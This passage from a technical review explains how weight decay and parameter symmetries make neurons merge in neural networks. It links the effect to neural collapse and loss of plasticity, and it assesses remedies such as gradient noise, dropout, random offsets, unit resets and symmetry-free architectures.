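The weights become exactly equal at a finite γ, even though weight decay usually shrinks quantities without making them zero. Minimising ½(s − 1)² + γs², for example, gives s = 1/(1 + 2γ), which is never zero. But a loss with a mirror symmetry depends on the half-difference s only through s². Minimising −½cs² + ¼s⁴ + γs² gives s² = c − 2γ until γ reaches c/2, and s = 0 from then on. Ziyin points out that, in terms of z = s², the penalty is γz, which has the form of an L1 penalty, a penalty on absolute size that statisticians use to set coefficients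 exactly to zero.

### Redundant neurons merge easily

If the data loss does not depend on the difference between two neurons, any amount of weight decay makes them equal. Ziyin gives the example (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + γ(w₁² + w₂²), where the data loss depends only on the sum of the weights. For every positive γ, the minimum is at w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + γ), so the neurons merge without their weights becoming zero.

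The copies created by neuron splitting behave similarly when the activation function is smooth. Without weight decay, they can share the outgoing weight in any proportion and the network stays at a stationary point. With weight decay, the gradient for each copy's incoming weights has two terms. The data term is proportional to the copy's share of the outgoing weight, while the penalty term is the same for both copies. These terms can cancel for both copies only if the shares are equal or the incoming weights are zero. Weight decay therefore reduces the line of stationary points to the equal split, which lies in the equal-neuron subspace.

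A layer could also work without the second copy. If n equal copies with incoming weights w split a total outgoing weight a equally, their penalty is γ(n|w|² + |a|²/n), which is lowest when n is close to |a|/|w|. With |w| = 1 and |a| = 3, the penalty is 10γ for one neuron, 6.5γ for two and 6γ for three. With |w| = |a| = 1, it is 2γ for one neuron and 2.5γ for two. Weight decay can therefore keep several equal neurons or shut down the spare ones, depending on |w| and |a|.

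### Useful differences need a much larger penalty

The threshold can be high, as in the case of the exponential neuron with two outputs, whose copies could lower the loss by specialising after a split. Expanding the penalised loss around the equal pair shows that the pair remains a saddle until γ reaches about 1.53. At that point the network outputs 0.66 for every input, although the targets range from 0 to 2, so it no longer fits the pattern that the copies could have learned by separating.

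Two quantities can make it worthwhile for neurons to separate: the inner Hessian and the vectors F, which measure how strongly each output pulls on the incoming weights. Both are proportional to the errors that remain after training. In a network that fits its data almost perfectly, both are small, and ordinary weight decay can merge spare neurons. Merging requires much stronger weight decay when the errors are large and a difference between neurons would reduce them.

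Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, found a harmful version of this effect in a four-layer fully connected network trained on MNIST. Under strong weight decay, the layer outputs varied along few directions and accuracy fell substantially. Breaking the symmetry by adding small fixed random offsets to the weights made the network perform much better at the same strength of weight decay, so the large penalty alone does not explain the loss of accuracy. In standard training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, small offsets made no significant difference to test accuracy, so any merging the symmetry caused there was not needed for accuracy and did not significantly reduce it.

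In a later paper, *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) go further. They conjecture that regularisation enforces a minimum distance between neurons that are not identical, so that only a limited number of different neurons can fit in a layer, however wide it is. The two-weight example shows that this does not hold for all symmetric losses, because the gap between the weights is 0.05 at γ = 0.024 and shrinks continuously to zero as γ approaches the threshold.

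Their proof of a special case does not establish the minimum distance for useful networks. It assumes that the gradients at any two points differ by at most a constant times the qth power of the distance between them. For q above 1, only a constant gradient satisfies this, which excludes every useful network. For q = 1, the proof gives no minimum distance, but it limits the number of different neurons at a global minimum if the gradient also becomes smoother at a suitable rate as that number grows.

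### ReLU neurons need not have equal sizes

With ReLU, weight decay can align two neurons without making them the same size. If we replace a neuron (w, a) with two copies, one with all its weights scaled by s₁ > 0 and the other by s₂ > 0, the copies together contribute (s₁² + s₂²)·a·ReLU(w·x), because ReLU(sz) = s·ReLU(z) for s > 0. Their penalty is γ(s₁² + s₂²)(|w|² + |a|²). The output and the penalty depend on s₁ and s₂ only through s₁² + s₂², so copies scaled by 0.8 and 0.6 give the same output and penalty as the original neuron alone, or as two copies each scaled by about 0.71.

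This is consistent with the averaging inequality. Replacing 0.8 and 0.6 with two copies of size 0.7 lowers both the penalty and the output by 2%, so the total loss rises if the output already had the best size for that γ. Stronger weight decay reduces s₁² + s₂², but it doesn't force the two sizes to be equal until the sum reaches zero and both neurons vanish.

Weight decay determines the balance between w and a within each neuron. Of all the rescalings that leave a ReLU neuron's output unchanged, the one with |w| = |a| has the lowest penalty. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) describes the same pattern in a simple linear model, where the penalty balances the two factors within each neuron but "not across neurons".

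Once each neuron is balanced, the penalty equals 2γ times the sum of |w||a| over the neurons. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) uses this L1 form in a theory of two-layer networks that learn from a teacher, where the penalty concentrates the student's neurons around the teacher's directions. Directions align because merging neurons that point in similar directions can lower the penalty. For example, suppose two balanced ReLU neurons have the same size and positive outgoing weights, point 20 degrees apart, and are active on the same training examples. A single neuron along the sum of their directions gives the same outputs on those examples with a 1.5% lower penalty. The penalty is also higher for copies that partly cancel. Copies with shares of 1.5 and −0.5 have twice the penalty of a single neuron that gives the same output.

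According to *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026), every neuron in an optimal two-layer ReLU network with this penalty either is active, with nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, or has all its weights equal to zero. Some optimal networks have the fewest possible active neurons. By the scaling argument, a wider layer can split those neurons into more copies without changing the total loss.

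Theiss and colleagues, in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, work out which networks have the smallest sum of squared weights among those that compute the same function and are related by symmetries. For networks with one hidden layer and an activation such as ReLU, they derive a lower bound on this sum. A network reaches the bound exactly when it meets three conditions:

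- Neurons that are not needed for the function have only zero weights.
- Every remaining neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of equal length.
- Neurons that do the same job have shares that are not negative and add up to 1.

The rule places no other constraint on the shares, so it does not make copies equal. It applies directly to weight decay because, at a global minimum of the penalised loss, no other network with the same function can have a smaller sum of squares. Such a network would have a lower total loss.

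The rule does determine how similar the layer's responses to different inputs are, which the function alone does not. Theiss and colleagues measure this similarity with a matrix whose entries give the overlap between the responses to each pair of inputs. Without the rule, wide ReLU networks that compute the same function can have almost any pattern of overlaps if the inputs are few enough compared with their dimension. Under the rule, a group of copies pointing in the same direction makes the same total contribution to the matrix however the shares are divided, so the matrix is the same whether the group is one large neuron or ten small copies.

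In some cases more than one pattern remains. One example is the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Three ReLU neurons that become active to the right can produce it, and so can three that become active to the left, with the same weight-decay penalty. With three to five neurons, the rule therefore leaves two possible matrices. With six or more, the network can also mix the two solutions in any proportion.

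### Correlated neurons in ResNet-18

Ziyin looked for merged neurons in a ResNet-18 with about 10 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. Training used batches of 128, a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9. One run had weight decay of 0.001 and the other had none. Ziyin recorded the activity of the 128 neurons in the last hidden layer on 2,000 test images and calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons. The neurons trained with weight decay formed blocks whose members responded very similarly, while such blocks were rare in the run without it.

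The result matches the prediction, but correlated activity is weaker evidence than equal weights. A perfect correlation means only that one neuron's activity is a rescaled and shifted version of the other's. The outgoing weights can still differ, and they must also match for the neurons to lie in an equal-neuron subspace.

Neurons with different incoming weights can also have correlated activity. If the features that reach the layer vary along only a few directions, many of its 128 neurons will respond in similar ways. Ziyin found the same blocks before and after the activation function and takes this as evidence that symmetry, not linearity, causes them. But features that vary along only a few directions could also produce similar blocks at both stages. Both runs had gradient noise, so the comparison does not show whether weight decay would have been enough without it.

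Chen and colleagues compared the weights themselves in their image classifiers, but all of those runs used weight decay. An experiment that measured distances between weights with and without weight decay, at the same noise level, would isolate its effect better.

In 2025, Ziyin and colleagues trained student networks with 64 neurons per layer using Adam and a weight decay of 0.01. They sorted the first layer's neurons by the length of their weight vectors and counted how many of the 63 neighbouring pairs were less than 0.1 apart. The count rose with noisier labels, weaker inputs and simpler teachers. All three changes reduce what the student gains from having different neurons, so the threshold predicts this pattern. However, two neurons whose weights have both shrunk almost to zero are also less than 0.1 apart, so the count includes vanished neurons as well as merged ones.

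### The disputed link to neural collapse

Ziyin also uses the theorem to explain other effects, including neural collapse and loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn new tasks. Ziyin interprets the ResNet-18 experiment as showing that permutation symmetry in the fully connected layer can account for neural collapse, which the standard accounts explain differently.

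Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in 2020. It has three properties, as summarised in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025): each class's features cluster around their average, the averages spread out until the angles between them are as large as possible, and the output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average.

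In a table of activities with one row per neuron and one column per training image, neuron collapse makes rows equal, while neural collapse makes columns equal when their images belong to the same class. Either can occur without the other. For example, three neurons could respond to every image of the first class with (2, −1, −1), to the second with (−1, 2, −1) and to the third with (−1, −1, 2). The columns would then have collapsed completely, and the class averages would be 120 degrees apart, as far as three directions can be from one another, but no two neurons would be alike. If all three neurons were equal, the class averages would lie on a single line and could not be 120 degrees apart.

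The usual explanation starts from the unconstrained features model, which Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) introduced in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. The model treats each training image's feature vector as a free variable and optimises it together with the output layer's weights. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that most later theoretical work adopted this approach.

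A common version of the model penalises the squared length of each feature vector. If the output layer's weights are fixed, the best feature vector for an image minimises the prediction loss for that image plus this penalty. With the usual losses, this problem is strictly convex, so it has exactly one solution. All images in a class have the same target, and therefore the same problem and solution, so their columns become equal.

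This argument doesn't require interchangeable neurons. It holds even if the output layer's weights are fixed and differ from neuron to neuron, which prevents any swap in the last hidden layer. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) reports training a ResNet-18 with such an output layer. Fixing the layer reduced memory use by over 20%, and the network did as well on new data. However, the earlier layers still had interchangeable neurons, so the experiment is not a clean test of whether symmetry is necessary.

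The optimal arrangement does not require equal neurons either. *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (2024) describes the solution as fixed only up to scaling and rotation. Rotating all the feature vectors and output weights together preserves every angle but mixes the neurons' activities, so it can make equal neurons different.

The model treats features as free variables, which real features are not. Súkeník and colleagues answer this frequent objection for some modern architectures by proving that the global optima of deep residual networks and transformers with weight decay are approximately collapsed, and get closer to full collapse as depth increases. Training may not reach a global optimum, but their experiments on image and language data also show stronger collapse in deeper networks.

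Ziyin's explanation is better supported for one part of neural collapse, which is that the features vary in only a few directions. The unconstrained features model also has a symmetry, since rotating the features and the output weights together leaves the predictions unchanged. Ziyin's theorem shows that this kind of symmetry, combined with weight decay, can reduce the number of directions. But the features of ten classes of images could vary along only nine directions and still vary widely within each class.

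In 2025, Ziyin and colleagues went further and called permutation symmetry a necessary condition for neural collapse. They trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one ordinary and one with random offsets that removed the symmetry. Images of the same class had nearly identical features in the ordinary network but noticeably different ones in the other. In the main text, they argue that networks without the symmetry always use every available direction. In the appendix, however, they describe the features of both networks as low rank, with less clear gaps between the strong and weak directions in the network without symmetry. They also acknowledge later in the paper that neural collapse may have several causes.

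Besides breaking the permutation symmetry, the offsets make weight decay pull each weight towards a small random value instead of zero. Weights that the task does not need therefore never disappear, and they can keep passing on differences between images of the same class. When the researchers increased weight decay tenfold, the low-rank structure largely disappeared from the network with offsets. This fits their explanation, but the same result would be expected if stronger weight decay simply pulled the weights closer to their random values. A better control would give each weight a slightly different strength of weight decay, which would break the permutation symmetry while still pulling every weight towards zero.

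## Learning again after neurons have merged, and ways to separate them

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks after training on earlier ones. A network has lost plasticity if a freshly initialised network of the same architecture would learn the new task better. This can happen without catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task erases what the network learned on an old one. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) distinguishes between networks that fail to fit the new training data and networks that fit them but do poorly on new examples.

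Merged neurons may be one reason a network trained on one task has trouble learning another. Two identical neurons get identical gradients on any data, so neurons that become identical during the first task stay identical during the second, however different it is. More neurons can merge later, but ordinary training can't separate neurons that have merged exactly. Ziyin argues from this that a network's capacity can only fall from task to task.

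The argument applies only to neurons that share both incoming and outgoing weights. If they share only incoming weights, training on a new task generally separates them.

### A regression test with dead weights

Ziyin tested the argument on linear regression with 100 inputs, comparing a model that learned each weight directly with one that learned each weight as a product uw of two trained numbers. The second model has a rescaling symmetry, because multiplying u by a nonzero constant and dividing w by it leaves the product unchanged. If u and w are both zero, their gradients are also zero, because each gradient contains the other number as a factor, so training leaves the weight stuck at zero.

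The models trained on ten tasks in turn, each with 100 noisy data points, and started each task with the weights from the previous one. The number of dead weights rose steadily in the version with products but stayed minimal in the direct version. Adding weak random noise (variance 0.0001) to every gradient brought the number down to the direct version's level. Adding small fixed random offsets to the parameters also solved the problem.

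This is weak evidence about merged neurons. The model has no hidden neurons to swap. A dead weight also contributes nothing to the output, whereas two equal neurons still function as one neuron. All ten tasks have the same true weights, 0.01 for each input, so the model never has to learn anything new. Ziyin counted dead weights and did not compare how well the models learned the later tasks.

### Duplicated units in continual learning

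Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) studied duplicated neurons directly in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* and describe two traps. A frozen unit has an activation function with zero slope on every input, so its incoming weights get no gradient. Cloned units respond identically and receive identical error signals.

Frozen units can recover if the inputs change. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every image of one task may become active on images of the next. Exact clones can't recover this way, because their equality doesn't depend on the data.

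Joudaki and colleagues also prove that clones need not have identical weights. Suppose two neighbouring layers each contain a pair of clones. Label the first pair A and B and the second pair C and D, and set these weights between them:

| | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|
| From A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| From B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A and B have the same output, so C and D each receive 1.0 times that output. C and D send back the same error signal, so A and B each receive 1.0 times that signal. All four weights have the same gradient, so training changes them by equal amounts, and the pairs remain clones even though their weights differ. The general condition is that every neuron in a group sends the same total weight to each other group and receives the same total weight from it.

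Joudaki and colleagues name weight decay as a possible exception, but ordinary weight decay multiplies every weight by the same factor, so equal totals stay equal. Only a penalty that differs between weights would separate the clones.

One experiment tested whether duplicates form on their own. It split the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, into 40 tasks of five classes, and trained a fully connected network, a plain convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer for 500 steps on each task. As training accuracy fell, the fraction of dead or duplicate units rose, although the pattern varied with the architecture. The runs used Adam without weight decay, so weight decay can't explain these duplicates.

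Their count of duplicates is loose because it includes any two neurons whose activities have a cosine similarity above 0.95, which allows an angle of about 18 degrees. The test also ignores outgoing weights, so some of these pairs may be free to separate on the next task. Near copies can separate given enough training, but each task lasts only 500 steps, so a pair that could eventually separate may still be useless for an entire task.

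The theory of why duplicate neurons form is less certain than that of why they persist. Joudaki and colleagues prove, for normally distributed inputs, that a nonlinear activation function makes a layer's signals more diverse unless every pair of signals is either uncorrelated or perfectly correlated. They conclude that a layer whose diversity has stopped changing must be a mixture of uncorrelated neurons and copies, and they expect neural collapse to push networks towards this state. But neural collapse doesn't require such correlations, since every pair has a correlation of −0.5 in the example of complete neural collapse with three different neurons.

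*Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* gives a cleaner example in two-neuron ReLU networks. Separating the neurons would have lowered the loss on a new task, but in most of the networks trained longest on the old task, the neurons never separated. It is still unclear how much of the plasticity loss in large networks has this cause.

### Other causes of plasticity loss

Researchers have proposed many other causes. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) lists several, including inactive ReLU neurons and weights that have grown very large. Adam's step size limits how far a weight can move in one update, so a large weight takes many steps to change substantially. A neuron can also nearly stop learning if its incoming and outgoing weights are all close to zero.

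No single measurement explains every case of lost plasticity. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) examined the rank of the features, the number of saturated units, the size of the weights and the rank of the weight matrices. For each of these, the researchers could construct some learning problems in which it rose with plasticity and others in which it fell as plasticity rose. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) considered shrinking updates, inactive neurons and falling feature rank, and found that none of them explained the loss in every setting it tested. Of these measurements, feature rank comes closest to counting duplicate neurons, because merging neurons lowers it.

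According to *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), several independent mechanisms can cause plasticity loss, so fixing one may leave another in place. Separating copied neurons would then help only where copies are the main problem.

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* reports that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when tasks change gradually, and that blending one task into the next reduces it. Blending might prevent neurons from merging, but it can't separate neurons that are already equal.

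### Which kinds of noise separate copies

Noise separates two equal neurons only if it affects them differently. Suppose training adds random vectors n₁ and n₂ to their gradients. After one step with learning rate η, their weights differ by η(n₂ − n₁). If both neurons get the same noise, this difference is zero.

The noise in ordinary SGD, whether it comes from random batches, wrong labels or randomly cropped images, affects all copies of a neuron equally. Adding independent noise to each weight's gradient gives the copies different updates.

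How merged neurons evolve next depends on the curvature h in the direction that separates them. One example uses a learning rate of 0.01 and adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight.

- At a saddle with h = −0.1, one noisy step typically creates a gap of 0.00014. Gradient descent without further noise widens this gap by 0.1% per step, so it reaches 1 after about 8,900 steps.
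- At a minimum with h = 1, the gap settles at a typical size of √(η/h) times the noise level, or 0.001. If the noise stops, the gap closes again.

A single noisy step can be enough to separate merged neurons at a saddle, but at a minimum they stay nearly identical however long the noise lasts. Batch noise can also pull neurons together at a saddle. One small disturbance then usually fades, so the independent noise has to continue.

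Joudaki and colleagues tested how noise affects exact copies of hidden units. They trained a base network on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, doubled its width by copying every hidden unit, and trained the wider network for another 500 epochs. They measured how alike the copies were by the share of variation in the units' activity that the average of each pair explained, with a score of 1 for perfect copies.

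In the fully connected network, the copies stayed together under both SGD and Adam, although the weights followed different paths. The researchers controlled the random seeds and used deterministic computation, which probably matters, because rounding noise was enough to separate ConstNet's identical channels. Independent gradient noise separated the copies. A single noisy step at a relative strength of 0.01 was enough to start the separation, and stronger noise generally separated them faster.

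In the formula that Joudaki and colleagues give, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01 times the length of the gradient. The doubled network has about a million weights, so if the formula applies to the whole gradient at once, the full noise vector is about ten times as long as the gradient.

The vision transformer also left the state of exact copies after a small disturbance, but it did not move far from it. The copies may have been near a minimum, or the negative curvature may have been too weak to separate them quickly. Joudaki and colleagues did not measure the curvature.

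### Dropout

Dropout, which separated ConstNet's channels, also separated the copies in the doubled fully connected network. If dropout switches off each neuron with probability 0.1, exactly one of the two copies is off on 18% of the examples, and only the active copy gets a gradient from those examples.

Dropout can also make redundancy useful. If two copies of a neuron split an outgoing weight between them, switching one off removes only part of their combined contribution. For a network with squared loss, the random variation dropout adds to the output is smallest when the copies split the weight equally. Dropout can therefore stop neurons from being exactly equal while still favouring neurons that compute similar functions.

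This may be one reason dropout helps less outside the copying experiment. In a continual regression task, Joudaki and colleagues found dropout's effect could be mixed or even harmful. They suggest dropout can interfere with consolidating what the network has just learned.

### Fixed random offsets

Another remedy is to give each weight its own small random target. Ziyin and colleagues call their version *syre*, short for "symmetry removal". If c is a list of fixed random numbers, one for each weight, the training loss becomes

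L(θ) + γ|θ − c|²

Two equal neurons have different targets, so their gradients differ by 2γ times the difference between the targets, and training separates them.

Adding the offsets inside the network and keeping ordinary weight decay gives the same result. Without weight decay, the offsets only change the starting point. Ziyin and colleagues prove that shifting the parameters moves a symmetry without removing it. Ziyin does not mention weight decay when describing the earlier regression experiment, so it is unclear why the offsets helped there.

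The offsets can remove the symmetry and still leave the neurons very similar. In the example of two weights with a target sum of 3 and a target product of 2, weight decay of γ = 0.03 makes both weights 1.428. If the penalty instead pulls one weight towards 0.01 and the other towards −0.01, they settle at about 1.46 and 1.40, still far from the values of 1 and 2 that solve the task.

Larger offsets separate neurons more strongly but interfere more with training. Ziyin and colleagues recommend offsets about 1% as large as typical starting weights. The push away from equality is proportional to both the size of the offsets and γ, so it can be very weak.

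In their most direct test, a two-layer ReLU network began training on MNIST with some hidden neurons identical. Under ordinary SGD or Adam, networks with more identical neurons got stuck at a higher training loss. With the offsets, the final loss no longer depended on how many neurons had started identical.

They also tested the method on ten versions of MNIST, each with its pixels in a different order. A small convolutional network learned the versions one after another with weight decay of 0.01. The ordinary network gradually lost feature rank and collapsed completely after the sixth task, while the network with offsets kept nearly full rank and about the same accuracy throughout. The low rank is consistent with merged neurons, but strong weight decay can also lower the rank by shrinking weights to zero. The offsets prevent both, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

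A reinforcement-learning test partly addresses this problem. A simulated four-legged robot had to keep walking while the friction of the ground changed every five million steps. The ordinary learning algorithm, PPO, soon lost both feature rank and performance. PPO with offsets and weight decay of 0.002 kept both and did better than PPO with weight decay alone, so the offsets helped beyond the effect of weight decay. The researchers did not check whether neurons in the failing networks had become copies of one another.

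### Resetting units

Continual Backpropagation, a method by Dohare and colleagues, regularly resets a small fraction of neurons during training. It chooses the neurons it estimates to be least useful, based on their activity and the size of their outgoing weights. A reset neuron gets new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it has no effect on the output. The method also adjusts the biases of the next layer to replace the old neuron's average contribution.

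Resetting one of two copies separates them immediately, and the new neuron can differ from the old one in any direction. But the method doesn't check for copies, so two copies with large outgoing weights can both score as useful even though one would be enough.

Joudaki and colleagues tested resets on a regression task whose inputs are strings of zeros and ones. Some bits change at random for every example, while others stay fixed for long periods and flip one at a time. A fixed network produces the correct answers, and the learner has to keep adapting because it is usually too simple to copy that network exactly. They trained the learner with SGD on 2.5 million examples and then switched to Continual Backpropagation for another 2.5 million.

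During the first half, feature rank fell and the loss rose. After the switch, both trends reversed and the fraction of duplicate features fell. Wider networks developed more duplicates under SGD, and the gap between the two methods grew with width. The resets also replace inactive neurons, so separating copies may not be the only cause of the improvement.

Normalisation layers, which keep the inputs to each neuron in a standard range, reduced the number of dead and duplicate units in the experiments with 40 tasks. But they can't separate exact copies, since both copies go through the same normalisation.

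### Architectures without interchangeable neurons

A network can also be built so that its neurons are never interchangeable. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this. The first keeps some of each neuron's incoming weights at fixed random values throughout training, with a different set of weights fixed for each neuron. The second uses an activation function that multiplies each neuron's input by a gate. The gate depends on a fixed random mixture of all the neurons in the layer, so it differs from neuron to neuron.

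To measure the effect, they trained pairs of networks from different random starts and averaged their weights. Averaging ordinary networks usually gives poor results because their neurons are in different orders. For an ordinary wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the averaged network's loss was 2.64 higher than the mean loss of the original pair. The increase was 1.49 with the gates and only 0.03 with fixed weights. This last result suggests that, with fixed weights, each neuron had much the same role in every run.

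The fixed weights had to be much larger than typical trainable weights to have this effect. In an example from Lim and colleagues, the fixed weights have a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 0.03 for the trainable weights. The modified networks often overfitted less but could take longer to train. The experiments did not test whether these architectures preserve plasticity over a sequence of tasks.

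Ziyin and colleagues report that their offsets prevented dead weights in a regression model with a rescaling symmetry, but fixed weights did not. However, they set the parameter for the size of the fixed weights to only 0.01, which may have weakened the method. Lim and colleagues designed the fixed-weight method mainly for permutation symmetry.

Removing the symmetry from the architecture does not guarantee that neurons behave differently on real data. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) shows that neurons with different fixed weights can often compute the same functions, because real inputs are highly correlated.

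Suppose two pixels always have the same brightness. One neuron can train only its weight from the first pixel, and another can train only its weight from the second, with the other weight fixed at zero. The architecture treats the neurons differently, but they can compute the same functions on these data. If both neurons start with the same trainable incoming weight and the same outgoing weights, they get equal gradients and remain copies.

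Large fixed weights help because two neurons with different fixed weights need trainable weights of different sizes to do the same job. Weight decay, or any other tendency towards small weights, then favours a particular assignment of jobs to neurons. Bürgin and colleagues show that when the fixed weights dominate, the penalty for swapping two neurons depends mainly on the distance between their fixed weights, measured only along directions in which the data vary.

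For random fixed weights of size f, their lower bound on the smallest such distance among m neurons scales as f·√k·m^(−2/k), where k is the number of directions in which the inputs vary. With 512 neurons and ignoring constant factors, the bound is 0.000004f for k = 1, 0.9f for k = 10 and 8.8f for k = 100. A wide layer whose inputs vary in very few directions can therefore contain almost interchangeable neurons, even without an exact symmetry.

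Strong fixed weights keep neurons apart, but they can also limit what the neurons learn. If the fixed weights dominate the trainable ones, each neuron stays close to the random function it started with. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network in this state can't approximate certain targets well.

### Widening a network by copying its neurons

Researchers sometimes copy neurons on purpose. They can train a small network, widen it by copying neurons without changing its output, and continue training, instead of training a large network from the beginning. The extra width is useless unless the copies then separate.

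Net2Net, which Tianqi Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens introduced in 2015, copies randomly chosen neurons and divides each neuron's outgoing weights by its number of copies. This puts the copies in an equal-neuron subspace. The researchers recommend adding a little noise to the copies unless something in training, such as dropout, already treats them differently.

Without such a step, the doubled networks of Joudaki and colleagues can compute only what the originals could, though each training update takes more computation. When layers of 128 neurons are doubled to 256, the matrix between two of them grows from 16,384 weights to 65,536, but training can still move those weights in only 16,384 independent directions.

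The network with copied neurons doesn't follow the original's path exactly. Under SGD, as with a single pair of equal neurons, the first layer's weights change half as fast as in the original, and the total weight from a pair to an output changes twice as fast. Between hidden layers, the total weight from a pair to a neuron changes at the original speed. A difference between the two networks' loss curves therefore doesn't show that the copies have separated.

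Dividing the outgoing weights unequally is a simple alternative to noise, but it works only if the original neuron still has a gradient. When the small network has reached a stationary point, the copies begin to separate only if the data change or something else disturbs the weights.

Splitting steepest descent, which Liu, Wu and Wang proposed in 2019, is a way to choose the disturbance deliberately. It trains the small network until its loss stops falling, then splits neurons whose inner Hessian has a negative eigenvalue into two equal copies each. It moves the two copies in opposite directions along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. This would lower the loss for the exponential neuron that fits a U shape.

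Noise would not help the exponential neuron that fits a bump, because its equal copies are at a minimum, unless the noise were strong enough to carry them out of it. Dividing the outgoing weight into shares of 1.5 and −0.5 would work, because this turns the minimum into a saddle. Ding and colleagues similarly conclude from their classification that whether widening the network creates a way to lower the loss depends on which neuron is copied and how its outgoing weight is divided.

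For networks with several outputs, checking only the inner Hessian is not enough to decide whether to split a neuron. In the example with two outputs, this check would not select the neuron for splitting, even though its copies could be adjusted to lower the loss.

Even when copies separate, the widened network may not match one that was wide from the start, as Blumenfeld and colleagues found with copied incoming weights. Adding a little independent noise solved that problem, but the networks had not yet been trained. Joudaki and colleagues leave open whether a network that escapes from a cloned state after training can find solutions as good as those of a freshly initialised one.
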